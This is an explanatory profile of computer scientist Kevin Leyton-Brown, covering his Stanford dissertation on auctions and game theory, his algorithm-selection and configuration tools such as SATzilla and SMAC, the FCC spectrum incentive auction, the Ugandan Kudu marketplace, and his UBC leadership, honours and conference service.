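# Kevin Leyton-Brown: career, research and leadership in artificial intelligence

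## Who is Kevin Leyton-Brown, and what did he do at Stanford?

Kevin Leyton-Brown is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where he directs the Centre for AI Decision-making and Action (CAIDA). He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under Canada's national AI strategy, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. According to UBC's *Brief Biography*, he mostly studies the intersection of machine learning with either electronic markets or the design of heuristic algorithms, which use good rules of thumb to tackle hard problems, and he has recently begun working on large language models. His career is of interest because it combines two kinds of work usually done by different people. Economists write the rules of auctions, and computer scientists make programs run quickly. An auction of many goods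 at once needs both, because it cannot be held unless a computer can work out who won.

Leyton-Brown earned a BSc at McMaster University in Ontario in 1998. At Stanford he earned a master's degree (in 2001 according to his web biography, in 2002 according to his CV) and, in 2003, a doctorate. He became an assistant professor at UBC in January 2004, an associate professor with tenure in July 2009 and a full professor in July 2014.

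His adviser at Stanford was Yoav Shoham, a specialist in systems of many interacting agents, with whom he later wrote two textbooks. In the acknowledgements of his 2003 dissertation, *Resource Allocation in Competitive Multiagent Systems*, Leyton-Brown recalls that Shoham could find in five minutes the weak point of an argument that Leyton-Brown had accepted for a month. Moshe Tennenholtz, a visiting scholar from the Technion in Israel, "all but co-advised" him. Eugene Nudelman, a fellow student and officemate, worked with him on the chapters about predicting running times. The biography also lists undated consulting for Trading Dynamics, Ariba and Cariocas, companies in the new industry of online auctions and trading.

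### Games, bundles and formulas

The dissertation is about dividing scarce resources among agents (people, firms or pieces of software) whose interests differ. If they all wanted the same outcome, they could pool what they know and compute the best division. When they don't, an agent may do better by lying, so the rules have to make it in each agent's interest to be honest.

Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep right or both keep left. A set of rules can similarly have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, which is a recurring problem in the thesis.

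In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of goods as well as single goods. This helps a buyer who wants a television and a video recorder together, and who might win only one if the seller auctioned them separately. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale when they sell radio licences, because a telephone company may want the same frequency band in several regions.

Choosing the winners is the difficult part. Suppose one bidder offers $10 for good A, another offers $9 for good B, and a third offers $17 for both. Each good can go to only one buyer, so the seller accepts the first two bids, which bring in $19, over the third, which would bring in $17. Bidders may bid on any bundle of goods, and the number of possible bundles grows from three with two goods to 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, with 20.

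Formally, bid *i* has a price *pᵢ* and a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the seller accepts the bid and 0 if not. The seller maximises the sum of *pᵢxᵢ*, subject to the constraint that each good appears in at most one accepted bid. Computer scientists call this the winner determination problem.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For example, setting y to true makes "(x or y) and (not-x or y)" true whatever x is, but no assignment makes "x and not-x" true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for SAT, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Winner determination looks quite different from SAT but is at least as hard, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would supply one for SAT. Yet many instances of both problems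 are easy in practice, and the second half of the thesis is about why some are and others aren't.

### Incentives, cartels and crowded beaches

The first half covers game theory and opens with an example from radio. A station giving away concert tickets may get too many calls at the same time. If it announces that the ninth caller will win, people no longer benefit from calling immediately, so the calls spread out. Leyton-Brown, Shoham and three colleagues asked how a computer network could spread out its use in the same way when all its users prefer the same time slot.

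In their model, the network charges a flat fee *m* and waives it for a given slot with probability *p*. A user who values the slot at *v* can expect a net gain of *v* − (1 − *p*)*m*. Say the fee is $4, and a film is worth $5 to everyone at seven o'clock and $3 at nine. Without waivers, everyone comes at seven. If the network waives the nine o'clock fee half the time, either slot leaves a user $1 ahead on average.

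However, users who are indifferent between slots have no firm reason to keep to their own, and everyone turning up at seven is still an equilibrium. The thesis proves that simple schemes of this kind cannot do better: if users have identical tastes and get no signals, and the network fixes the waivers in advance, users either all crowd into one slot or have no firm reason to stay where they are. One remedy is to suggest a slot to each user and then refuse waivers in any slot that draws more people than the network assigned to it. Users then strictly prefer their own slots, and everyone crowding into one slot is no longer an equilibrium. This works even when the network knows only upper and lower bounds on what users would pay, but the network loses more revenue as the gap between the bounds grows.

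In his dissertation chapter on bidding clubs, which he calls bidding rings there, Leyton-Brown considers auctions from the bidders' side. In a first-price auction the winner pays what he bid, so each bidder bids below his true valuation, and bids even lower when he expects fewer rivals. A ring's organiser exploits this by inviting several bidders, asking each for a valuation and entering only the highest of them in the auction. The auctioneer then announces fewer participants, and the bids fall. If the ring's bidder wins, he pays the auctioneer his bid and the organiser a further sum, which the organiser can share out among the members in advance.

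The protocol deters invitees from refusing to join a ring. If one declines, the organiser sends all the others into the auction, and the announced number of bidders jumps. Outsiders then bid more, because they have to allow for the chance that each announced bidder represents a ring, and the invitee who refused ends up worse off than if he had joined. Leyton-Brown and his coauthors proved that joining and reporting honestly to the organiser is an equilibrium, even with several rings in one auction and outsiders who know that rings may exist. Earlier work on first-price auctions had mostly assumed a single cartel containing every bidder, or outsiders who ignored the cartel.

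According to the abstract, members and non-members both gain at the auctioneer's expense, but this is true only in comparison with what would happen if that ring dissolved and its members bid separately. Compared with an auction with no rings at all, non-members do equally well, and members do better only if the organiser pays them. Declining all invitations is also an equilibrium. An auctioneer can defeat the scheme by accepting bids under false names or by keeping the winner secret, because a member can then give the organiser a low figure and secretly bid for himself, though public auctioneers may not be free to do this.

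Leyton-Brown and Tennenholtz introduced local-effect games, which describe large games compactly. In the standard example, ice cream sellers choose spots on a beach, and each loses business to others on the same spot and, to a different degree, to those on neighbouring spots. A full description of a game with 200 players would list a payoff for every combination of choices. A local-effect game needs only a graph of the spots, with a function of the number of players at a spot attached to each spot and each link.

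Unlike congestion games, an older family, local-effect games do not always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the thesis gives a counterexample with three actions and eleven players. It identifies exactly which classes of local-effect games reduce to congestion games. Outside those classes, it proves that such an equilibrium still exists under certain conditions, chiefly that a crowd on one spot lowers the payoffs of players on neighbouring spots at least as much as those of its own members. In that equilibrium, no two occupied spots are neighbours. For games these proofs do not cover, the evidence is experimental. When players moved one at a time to their best available spot, they usually reached an equilibrium within a second of computing time. This included a game with 200 players on a five-by-five grid, where the corners were the most popular spots because they have the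 fewest neighbours.

### Choosing the winners, and a fair test

The second half of the thesis covers winner determination. With Shoham, Tennenholtz and Yuzo Fujishima, Leyton-Brown had written a program called CASS that always finds the best set of bids. It builds an allocation bid by bid, makes an optimistic estimate of what the remaining goods could fetch, and abandons a line of search when the total, even with that estimate, cannot beat the best allocation so far. A related program, CAMUS, handles auctions with many identical units of a good.

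It was hard to tell whether such a program was good, because hardly anyone had held a general combinatorial auction. With no real bids to test on, researchers made up random ones. Leyton-Brown, Mark Pearson and Shoham objected in 2000 that these bids resembled no plausible market. Every bundle of a given size was equally likely, so a bid for a computer and a monitor was no more likely than a bid for a computer and a refrigerator. Some schemes drew the price without regard to how many goods the bundle held. Another group had pointed out that in other schemes, as the number of bids grows, the same small bundles keep recurring, the best prices for them rise, and the problem becomes nearly trivial. An algorithm could look fast on such data for reasons that would not apply in a real auction.

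Their answer was the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), which generates bids from five situations economists had already described: routes through a rail network, adjacent plots of land, loosely related goods such as electronic parts, airport slots, and time on a factory machine. In the airport case, a simulated airline wants a take-off slot at one of four busy American airports and a landing slot at another, a suitable interval later. It offers less for late or slow flights and marks the alternatives as mutually exclusive because it needs only one flight. CATS also reproduces the older random schemes so that people could compare new results with published ones.

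Critics pointed out that several of the CATS distributions were easy to solve. Leyton-Brown took this as good news for anyone hoping to run such auctions, since it suggested that realistic bidding might be more tractable than random bidding. That inference depends on how realistic the generators are, which nobody could check with so few real bids available. He conceded that judging whether a randomly drawn map was "reasonable" is subjective.

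The suite did allow a proper comparison of CASS with CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package that had improved a great deal in the meantime. On about a thousand problems, CPLEX was faster 67% of the time. CASS was faster on 22%, often by a wide margin, so using it on those problems would save time if one could identify them in advance.

### Predicting how long a problem will take

An empirical hardness model is a statistical model that uses measurable features of a problem to predict how long an algorithm will run on it. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham built one for CPLEX.

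1. They collected problems. The largest set held 4,500, drawn from nine kinds of simulated auction, all with 1,000 bids and 256 goods. Everyone knew that bigger problems take longer, so they held size fixed in order to find out what else mattered.
2. They measured 35 features of each problem, all quick to compute, and kept 25 after discarding the redundant ones. One was the share of pairs of bids that conflict because they name the same good.
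3. They ran CPLEX on every problem and recorded the time, which varied from a hundredth of a second to 22 hours. Collecting all the data took about three years of processor time.
4. They fitted a regression, a formula that combines the features into an estimate, on 80% of the problems. It estimated the logarithm of the running time, so that being wrong by a factor of ten counted equally for a short run and a long one.
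5. They predicted the times of the remaining 20% and compared them with the real ones.

The simplest version, a weighted sum of the features, predicted times to within a factor of ten in 93% of cases. This error was relatively small, since the times spanned more than six powers of ten. A quadratic version, which also used products of pairs of features, was much more accurate. The table gives the average error in powers of ten on the unseen problems.

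| Problem size | Weighted sum | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bids, 256 goods | 0.399 | 0.183 |
| 1,000 bids, 144 goods | 0.437 | 0.272 |
| 2,000 bids, 64 goods | 0.254 | 0.163 |

An error of 0.399 means being off by a factor of about 2.5, and 0.183 by about 1.5. But the test problems came from the same generators as the training problems, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would work on a new kind of auction. The team also stopped CPLEX early on the hardest problems, so their full running times are unknown.

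Besides producing forecasts, the models helped explain what made problems hard. Prices hardly mattered once the formula included the conflicts between bids. CPLEX slowed down when there were many conflicts, which was surprising because conflicts leave fewer combinations to search. At each step, CPLEX solves a simplified problem in which a fraction of a bid can win, and Leyton-Brown's explanation is that every extra conflict makes that step take longer. The hardest problems had many conflicts and a simplified solution far from whole numbers. CASS skips the fractional step, which helps explain the cases where it beat CPLEX.

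This led to an algorithm portfolio, a set of algorithms from which a program picks one or more for each new problem. The Stanford team fitted models to predict the running times of CPLEX, CASS and a third program, then ran whichever had the shortest predicted time. The portfolio was about three times as fast on average as CPLEX alone, even counting the time spent measuring features. Excluding that time, it took only 5% longer than it would have if it had always chosen the fastest program.

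Leyton-Brown also concluded that designers should build algorithms that do well where the existing portfolio does badly, even if they don't beat the best algorithm on average. He and his colleagues used their models to make CATS generate more of these cases, and produced problems 100 times harder on the airport distribution and 50 times harder on the factory distribution than any they had seen from those generators before. The same techniques also worked outside auctions, on SAT. According to a footnote, they took second and third places in several categories of the 2003 international SAT competition. This work was the start of the solver SATzilla.

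## What did his research at UBC contribute to algorithms and markets?

At UBC, Leyton-Brown turned the methods of his dissertation into software for others to use, and the American government used one of the resulting programs to help run a $19.8 billion auction. The first program was SATzilla, a solver that had competed in 2003 and that he rebuilt with his colleague Holger Hoos and the doctoral students Lin Xu and Frank Hutter.

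### Choosing a solver for each formula

Suppose one SAT solver takes 10 seconds on a first formula and 1,000 on a second, while another takes 1,000 seconds on the first and 10 on the second. Both average 505 seconds, so their averages give no reason to prefer either. A program that always picked the faster solver for each formula would average 10 seconds, and one that picked the slower solver a tenth of the time would still average only 109.

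*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), which first appeared in a journal in 2008, explains how the program of that name chooses a solver. The program starts by running one or two solvers for a few seconds, because many formulas are so easy that measuring them would waste time. In the version for mixed problems, the first solver solved 43% of the formulas within five seconds. SATzilla then measures 48 features of any formula still unsolved, such as the number of conditions per variable and the progress a simple search makes in one second. Like the Stanford portfolio, it uses empirical hardness models to predict how long each solver will take, and picks the fastest. If the measuring takes more than a minute, SATzilla uses a backup solver instead.

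The team trained the models on formulas from earlier competitions, using seven solvers that other researchers had written. They stopped any run that reached 20 minutes, so they had no true running times for the hardest cases. They estimated how long those runs would have taken, refitted the models with the estimates, and repeated this until the estimates stabilized. Recording the unfinished runs as 20 minutes long would have biased the predictions.

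They trained their program to predict how long each solver would take, rather than simply to name the best one, as others had done. Predicted times show how much a wrong choice matters. Choosing a solver that takes 11 seconds when another takes 10 hardly matters, but choosing one that takes 1,000 matters a lot, and a method that counts only right and wrong answers would treat both mistakes the same.

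SATzilla took an average of 159 seconds on test formulas of all kinds, compared with 389 for the best single solver. It was more than three times as fast as the best single solver on random formulas, but only about 23% faster on industrial ones, where measuring the features often took too long. The team had first discarded the formulas that none of the seven solvers could finish, about a third of the collection, so the averages exclude them.

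The 2007 SAT competition was a better test, because its organisers chose the formulas and more than 30 solvers took part. SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. It won nothing for satisfiable random formulas. The best solvers in that category used local search, which starts with a guess and keeps repairing it. The team had kept such solvers out of the main portfolio because they can never prove that a formula has no solution, so on those formulas they would run until time ran out. A later version predicted competition points instead of running times. Since an unsuccessful run earns no points, the team could include local search.

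The paper won the 2010 IJCAI-JAIR prize, which honours articles in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) called SATzilla the most successful portfolio for SAT, but also complex and hard to reimplement. Nikolić's simpler system finds the most similar formulas in past data and chooses a solver based on the results for those formulas.

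### Letting a program choose the settings

SATzilla uses each solver with fixed settings, but users can change the settings of most solvers. Version 10 of CPLEX, the commercial package from the Stanford experiments, had about 80 settings that affect its search. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. People usually adjusted a few by hand and left the rest unchanged.

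Algorithm configuration automates this. Let θ be one complete choice of settings and *c*(θ) the program's average running time with those settings on some class of problems. The task is to find the θ that minimizes *c*(θ). Nobody can write *c* as a formula, so the only way to learn about a θ is to run the program with it, often many times.

ParamILS, by Hutter, Hoos, Leyton-Brown and Thomas Stützle, first tunes a program as a patient person would, changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that makes the program faster, until no single change helps. The settings may still be far from the best combination, so where a person would stop, ParamILS changes several at random, repeats the search from there, and keeps or discards the result.

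The main difficulty is deciding how many test runs to give each combination. A search that tests each one once is quick but unreliable, and in one experiment it chose settings that were worse than the defaults on new problems. Using a hundred runs for each makes the search reliable but slow. One version of ParamILS therefore gives more runs to combinations that look promising. It can also stop a run as soon as the combination has used too much time to beat the one it is being compared with.

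In *ParamILS* (2014, first published in 2009), Hutter, Hoos and colleagues tested the method on CPLEX, whose maker had put great effort into good default settings. They split each of five sets of problems in half, searched for settings on the training half, and measured the results on the other. For each set, they ran ten searches, each with two days of processor time, and kept the settings that did best on the training half. The table gives average times in seconds for the version of the method that concentrates on promising combinations. An unfinished run counts as ten times the limit, which was 300 seconds during the search.

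| Problems | Default settings | Settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions, generated by CATS | 72 | 10.5 |
| Assigning jobs to machines | 5.37 | 2.35 |
| Planning production lots | 712 | 23.4 |
| Knapsack problems | 64.8 | 1.19 |
| Estimating RNA energy parameters | 969 | 525 |

The penalty for unfinished runs exaggerates some of these gains. Hutter and colleagues put the average speed-up on the first four sets at 2 to 23 times. On the RNA problems, the advantage disappeared when they let runs continue for an hour, because the search had favoured settings that did well within five minutes. One of the ten knapsack searches stopped its test runs so early that none finished, and it chose settings that could not solve any of the test problems.

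The most impressive result was for SPEAR, a SAT solver with 26 parameters. Its developer had built it for checking software, generated the test problems himself and spent a week tuning it by hand. SPEAR still could not solve some of them after days of running. After ParamILS configured it for those problems, it was over 500 times faster on average, and none took longer than 20 seconds. The group also used ParamILS to design new solvers with SATenstein, a framework with 41 parameters that combines parts of existing local search programs. These solvers beat eleven leading local search programs on all six kinds of problem the group tried. Using ParamILS to configure itself made no significant difference.

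In 2011, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced SMAC in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*. Unlike ParamILS, which only compares results, SMAC models how settings affect speed. After each round of tests, it fits a random forest that predicts running time from the settings and from features of the problem, much as an empirical hardness model does. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. The average of their predictions gives the estimate, and the spread gives a measure of uncertainty. SMAC uses the model to pick promising settings, then compares them with the best found so far on problems the current best has already been tested on. It gives new settings more runs while they keep up with the current best and drops them once they fall behind.

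Across 17 tests on SAT solvers and CPLEX, all with short time limits, SMAC compared favourably with ParamILS and with a rival genetic algorithm. SMAC could not yet cut off bad runs early, and its designers expected it to do poorly on some tasks with long limits. They also found that the racing procedure was surprisingly effective with settings drawn at random, so SMAC's results were not due to the model alone.

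The same problem arises in machine learning, where a user must choose both a learning method and its settings. Choosing the method first can rule out the best one, because a method that looks poor with its default settings may perform best after tuning. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012; final publication 2013) treated the choice of method as one more setting and searched over everything together. It covered all the classification methods in WEKA, a widely used software package: 27 basic methods, 10 that modify other methods, and 2 that combine several. On 21 datasets, the classifiers it found were often much better than those selected by standard approaches. The paper won a test-of-time award in 2023.

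These experiments are now old, but later software continued the approach. *SMAC3* presents a package that kept SMAC's random forests and can handle several layers of dependent choices, such as a learning method, its optimiser and the optimiser's own settings.

### Large games in a small space

Leyton-Brown also continued his work on games, developing action-graph games with his student Albert Jiang. These generalise the local-effect games of his dissertation. A player's payoff depends only on his own action and on how many players chose each of the actions linked to it. For example, 20 ice cream sellers might each choose one of 10 spots in a row, where a seller cares only about rivals on his own spot and the spots on either side. A full table would need a payoff for every player in each of 10²⁰ combinations. An action-graph game needs at most 1,540 numbers per spot, or 15,400 altogether,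 because it records only how many of the 19 rivals are on those three spots. It also allows the effects of neighbouring spots to combine in any way, whereas a local-effect game could only add them up. Jiang and Leyton-Brown also showed how to calculate expected payoffs directly from the compact form, a step that many methods of finding a Nash equilibrium repeat many times.

### Buying back the airwaves

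Auctions and solvers came together in the American "incentive auction" of 2016–17. Television stations held frequencies that mobile companies wanted, but a mobile network needs a large continuous block, and any one station inside the block could demand an exorbitant price. In 2012 Congress removed that power by guaranteeing each station a channel, though not necessarily its current one. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), could then buy out some stations and move the rest to channels closer together. *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem* (2016) reports that 1,877 stations could sell and 62 mobile operators could buy.

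The economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal worked on the auction's design. Leyton-Brown and his students Neil Newman and Alexandre Fréchette built SATFC, the program that checked whether stations would fit.

1. The FCC offered each station an opening price to give up its licence. A station could accept or leave the auction, in which case it kept the right to some channel.
2. The software went through the stations still in the auction one at a time. For each, it checked whether that station and all those that had left could share the reduced set of channels without interference.
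3. If they could, the FCC offered the station a lower price, and it could again accept or leave.
4. If they could not, the station's price froze, and the FCC would buy it out at that price.
5. The buying ended when every station had left, had a frozen price or had reached a price of zero.

The FCC then auctioned the cleared frequencies to mobile companies. If their bids did not cover the costs, it tried again with a smaller block.

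Suppose three stations all interfere with one another, only two channels remain, and the FCC is currently offering each station $6 million. The first two refuse $5 million and leave the auction, which fills both channels. The third no longer fits, so the FCC buys it for $6 million. The same thing happens if the software runs out of time before determining whether a station fits, so the FCC may pay $6 million for a station that would have sold for $2 million.

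An auction needed tens of thousands of these checks, one after another, each taking a few minutes at most. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, turned each check into a SAT problem with a variable for every pairing of a station and a channel. Some clauses require each station to have a channel, and others forbid pairings that would interfere with each other. A problem involving every station had about 73,000 variables and 2.9 million clauses.

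Each check in the auction added one station to a group that already fitted, so the software could first try moving only the new station and its neighbours. If a set of stations fits, any smaller part of it also fits, and adding stations to a set that doesn't fit won't make it fit, so one stored answer could settle a huge number of later checks.

The team made such tricks options in a design with 191 parameters, including a choice between two adaptable solvers, one of them SATenstein. Instead of combining the options by hand, they had SMAC search the design using data from the FCC's own simulations. Another program, Hydra, used SMAC repeatedly to build a portfolio, each time adding the algorithm that would most improve the existing set, as Leyton-Brown had recommended at Stanford. SATFC ran the resulting eight algorithms in parallel.

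To test SATFC, Newman and colleagues simulated 20 auctions and drew 10,000 of the harder checks from them. SATFC solved 96.03% within a minute. The best standard SAT solver solved 79.96%, 20 standard solvers running at once solved 81.58%, and CPLEX solved fewer than half.

Over 97% of the checks in these auctions were easy, so the solvers' overall success rates were similar, but the costs were not. The next table compares SATFC's results in national simulations with those of picoSAT, a standard solver, and a "greedy" check that only tries to add the new station without moving any other.

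| Checker | Checks solved | Average cost relative to SATFC |
|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.902% | 1 |
| picoSAT | 99.765% | 1.495 |
| Greedy | 98.031% | 3.550 |

Simulated auctions cost an average of $987 million more with picoSAT than with SATFC, and $5.114 billion more with the greedy check. These figures don't measure savings in the real auction. They imply that a simulated auction with SATFC cost about $2 billion, a fifth of what the FCC actually paid broadcasters. The simulations drew the stations' valuations from a model, left out some stations and assumed that each took its best immediate option. In a smaller simulation around New York, picoSAT did almost as well as SATFC, so the size of the advantage also depends on the setting. The case for a better checker is still strong, since auctions cost less with SATFC than with picoSAT in every national simulation.

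The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters and the government kept more than $7 billion after costs. The $50 billion in Leyton-Brown's CV was a forecast. The work won the 2018 Franz Edelman Award, a prize for practical uses of operations research, which Leyton-Brown shared with 18 others.

### A produce market by mobile phone

Kudu, a marketplace for farm produce in Uganda, had to work with much simpler technology. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, it grew out of research that began in 2010, when large differences in produce prices suggested that Ugandan markets were working badly. Farmers struggled to find buyers before their goods spoiled, and traders relied on word of mouth to find produce. Leyton-Brown and Newman worked on Kudu with John Quinn and Richard Ssekibuule of Makerere University in Kampala, and with Nicole Immorlica and Brendan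 Lucier of Microsoft Research.

A buyer or seller uses a basic mobile phone to enter a quantity, a price and a location. An algorithm looks for trades that would suit both sides and puts the buyer and seller in touch. A call centre and village helpers support the service. *Designing and Evolving an Electronic Agricultural Marketplace in Uganda* (Newman, Bergquist and colleagues, 2018) reported more than 21,000 users after two and a half years.

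Lauren Falcao Bergquist, Craig McIntosh and their colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether Kudu improved markets, which sign-ups alone could not show. The trial covered 236 markets in 110 sub-counties. According to J-PAL's *Building Market Linkages for Smallholder Farmers through a Digital Marketplace in Uganda*, 55 of the sub-counties were randomly chosen to get access. Before the trial, traders in these markets sold maize for 29% more than they paid farmers. Bergquist (2021), in *Building Agricultural Market Linkages*, notes that users also received price information by text message every two weeks. AgriNet, a Ugandan agricultural company, trained agents to promote the service. The trial therefore tested the matching algorithm together with the price messages and the agents' promotion.

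Trade between markets increased and price differences shrank, according to J-PAL. But few small farmers used Kudu, and nearly all the activity was among larger traders, although Newman, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Kudu*, had considered farmers' lack of information about the national market a central problem. Farmers in areas with a surplus still earned more from their crops, because trading partners became easier to find, more traders came to buy, and traders' profits fell.

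## What do his CIFAR chair, his UBC directorships and his honours consist of?

Leyton-Brown became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in April 2019, after doing most of the work described so far. The research organisation CIFAR runs these chairs as the main part of Canada's national AI strategy, to attract leading AI researchers and keep those already in the country. According to CIFAR, a chair provides long-term funding for the holder's research and for training students.

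Each chair is based at one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. None is in British Columbia, so a UBC professor has to join one in another province. UBC Science announced four new chairs in 2019, all in the computer science department. Leyton-Brown and Mark Schmidt joined Amii, Leonid Sigal joined Vector and Frank Wood joined Mila. Leyton-Brown remained a professor at UBC.

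According to his CV, the chair brought him $400,000 for 2019–23 and then $500,000 for 2024–29, or roughly $100,000 a year, which might support a few graduate students. UBC had five CIFAR chairs after the 2019 announcement and 14 by August 2025, according to CAIDA's *Introducing Dr. Ahmet Alacaoglu* (2025). In late 2026, McGill University reported that CIFAR had appointed six new chairs across Canada and renewed one.

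### CAIDA and AIM-SI

Leyton-Brown's main administrative job at UBC is running CAIDA. According to his CV, he became co-director with the AI researcher Alan Mackworth in October 2017 and sole director in July 2018. He still lists the post on his home page, along with an associate membership of the Vancouver School of Economics.

CAIDA is a network of professors who develop, analyse or apply AI systems that make decisions and act. They keep their posts in their own departments. UBC lists a philosopher of psychology, a mining engineer and an occupational therapist among the members. The centre runs seminars on AI methods, applications and ethics, as well as job fairs, open houses and events for companies. It also represents UBC's AI researchers to CIFAR and other outside organisations. Its sponsors include Microsoft and several UBC departments and faculties.

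CAIDA had over 50 professors when it began, according to ICICS, the UBC computing institute that houses it. Membership later reached 83, and Leyton-Brown's CV lists 140 members by April 2025. CAIDA now gives only a round figure of over 100 professors, in 30 departments and other units. Professors can join without changing jobs, so this growth mostly shows how far interest in AI has spread at UBC, not how many AI specialists the university has hired.

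Leyton-Brown also directs AI Methods for Scientific Impact (AIM-SI), a research cluster within CAIDA whose purpose was hiring. According to his CV, he proposed it unsuccessfully in 2020 and successfully in 2021. UBC Computer Science's *$23M investment at UBC to fuel research and teaching in AI* (2021) announced five new assistant professorships over two years, paid for by a university-wide recruitment fund.

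The case for the money was that UBC could not meet demand from students for more AI courses, or from scientists in every discipline for AI researchers to work with. According to CAIDA, UBC's strength in AI methods had stayed at a "steady state" for fifteen years while other leading universities expanded quickly. The cluster therefore looked for people who develop AI methods and want to use them with scientists in other fields. It also aimed to make the AI faculty more diverse.

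UBC eventually hired six people.

| Name | Department | Started |
|---|---|---|
| Geoff Pleiss | Statistics | 2023 |
| Ahmet Alacaoglu | Mathematics | 2024 |
| Saifuddin Syed | Statistics | 2025 |
| Peter West | Computer science | 2025 |
| Peter Yichen Chen | Computer science | 2025 |
| Serena Wang | Computer science | 2026 (planned) |

The computer science department paid for the sixth post, Chen's, itself, so the money did not come from the $23 million. Recruitment also took longer than the two years given in CAIDA's *UBC’s Big New Investment in AI for Scientific Impact*. The cluster's existing faculty grew from 14 at the launch to 26 by August 2025. West became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in October 2026, according to UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026). It is too early to judge CAIDA's prediction that meeting the demand would lead to more scientific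 breakthroughs, since most of the new professors have been at UBC for less than two years.

### Fellowships and awards

Leyton-Brown's early honours were mostly Canadian. In 2013 he won a prize for outstanding young researchers from Canada's association of computer science departments, now called CS-Can/Info-Can. The association credits him with the first methods for using machine learning to characterise how algorithms perform. It also mentions his work on the American spectrum auction, which began about three years after he won the prize.

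Leyton-Brown received the E.W.R. Steacie Memorial Fellowship in 2014. NSERC, Canada's federal science funder, gives it to outstanding researchers fairly early in their careers to let them concentrate on research. According to UBC Computer Science's *Biography*, ten computer scientists had received one since 1965. That is a small number even for an award open to all of science and engineering, though computer science was a tiny field early in that period.

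UBC has honoured him twice for his scholarship. In 2015 he received the Charles A. McDowell Award, which goes to a younger faculty member for excellent research in pure or applied science. In 2021 he became a Distinguished University Scholar, a title for professors with exceptional records. These honours are weaker evidence of his standing in the field than the outside awards, because he competed only with colleagues at UBC.

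He is also a fellow of three learned societies, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which elected him in 2018. It gives fellowships for important contributions to AI, usually sustained over at least ten years. The Royal Society of Canada, the national academy, elected him in 2023. It chooses fellows from the arts and humanities as well as the sciences.

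The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, made him a fellow in 2020. ACM (2021) honoured his work in AI, including machine learning, optimisation, multi-agent systems and computational game theory. Peers nominate candidates and a committee chooses among them. ACM chose 95 fellows that year from all of computing, out of a record number of nominations. That may be a better guide to how selective the fellowship is than ACM's description of its fellows as the top 1% of members, because many members are students or working programmers rather than researchers.

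Holger Hoos, his longtime collaborator, became an ACM Fellow in the same year for work on choosing and configuring algorithms automatically. He and Leyton-Brown did much of that work together, so ACM in effect honoured it twice. Yoav Shoham helped to nominate Leyton-Brown and called his achievements "breathtaking", according to UBC Computer Science's *Kevin Leyton-Brown elevated to 2020 ACM Fellow for lifetime achievements* (2021). Shoham is also his former adviser and coauthor, so strong praise from him is to be expected.

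His most selective individual honour is the Allen Newell Award, which he won in 2026 "for fundamental contributions to artificial intelligence and machine learning". ACM and AAAI give it jointly, usually to one or two people a year, for career work that has breadth within computer science or connects it to other disciplines. The previous year's winner was Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who works on robotics and multi-agent systems (ACM, 2025). Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who guided Leyton-Brown's doctorate, shared the 2012 award.

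He shared two awards for the spectrum auction, the Edelman Award and a 2024 Technology & Engineering Emmy. Both recognise a large team, so they are weak evidence of how much any one member contributed.

### Running conferences

Leyton-Brown was program co-chair of AAAI 2021, one of the largest general conferences on AI. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, while other fields use journals, so the people who run a conference's reviewing have a lot of influence over which research gets noticed.

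The conference received 9,034 submissions. Three reviews of each would have meant about 27,000 reviews, all due within a few weeks, so the organisers introduced a two-phase system. Each reviewed paper first got a small number of reviews, and the ones that did badly went no further. The organisers could then assign more reviewers to the remaining papers, where the decision was harder. The drawback is that a good paper with unlucky first reviews never reaches the second phase. The conference accepted 21% of the papers it reviewed.

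He now chairs the AAAI committee that appoints and advises each year's general and program chairs. Much of his other service has been in the smaller field where economics and computer science meet. He was program chair of its main ACM conference in 2012 and general chair in 2023, and he led the ACM interest group that runs it from 2015 to 2019. He has also been an associate editor of four journals. He was one of two people in charge of the socials for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

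Leyton-Brown also served on the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that plans to assess the field every few years for a century. The panel, which Stone chaired, published a report in 2016 on how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030.

### Books, courses and students

Shoham began the textbook *Multiagent Systems* in late 2001 and asked Leyton-Brown for help in 2004, when he realised he might never finish it otherwise. They rewrote it completely. They say that they contributed equally and that Shoham's name comes first only because he started the project (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009).

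Shoham and Leyton-Brown decline to define a multiagent system precisely, because the many existing definitions contradict one another. They use the term loosely for any system of several autonomous entities whose information or interests differ. Their opening example is a software agent that shops online for its owner. It has to know the owner's tastes and budget, and reason about the sellers' agents and rival buyers.

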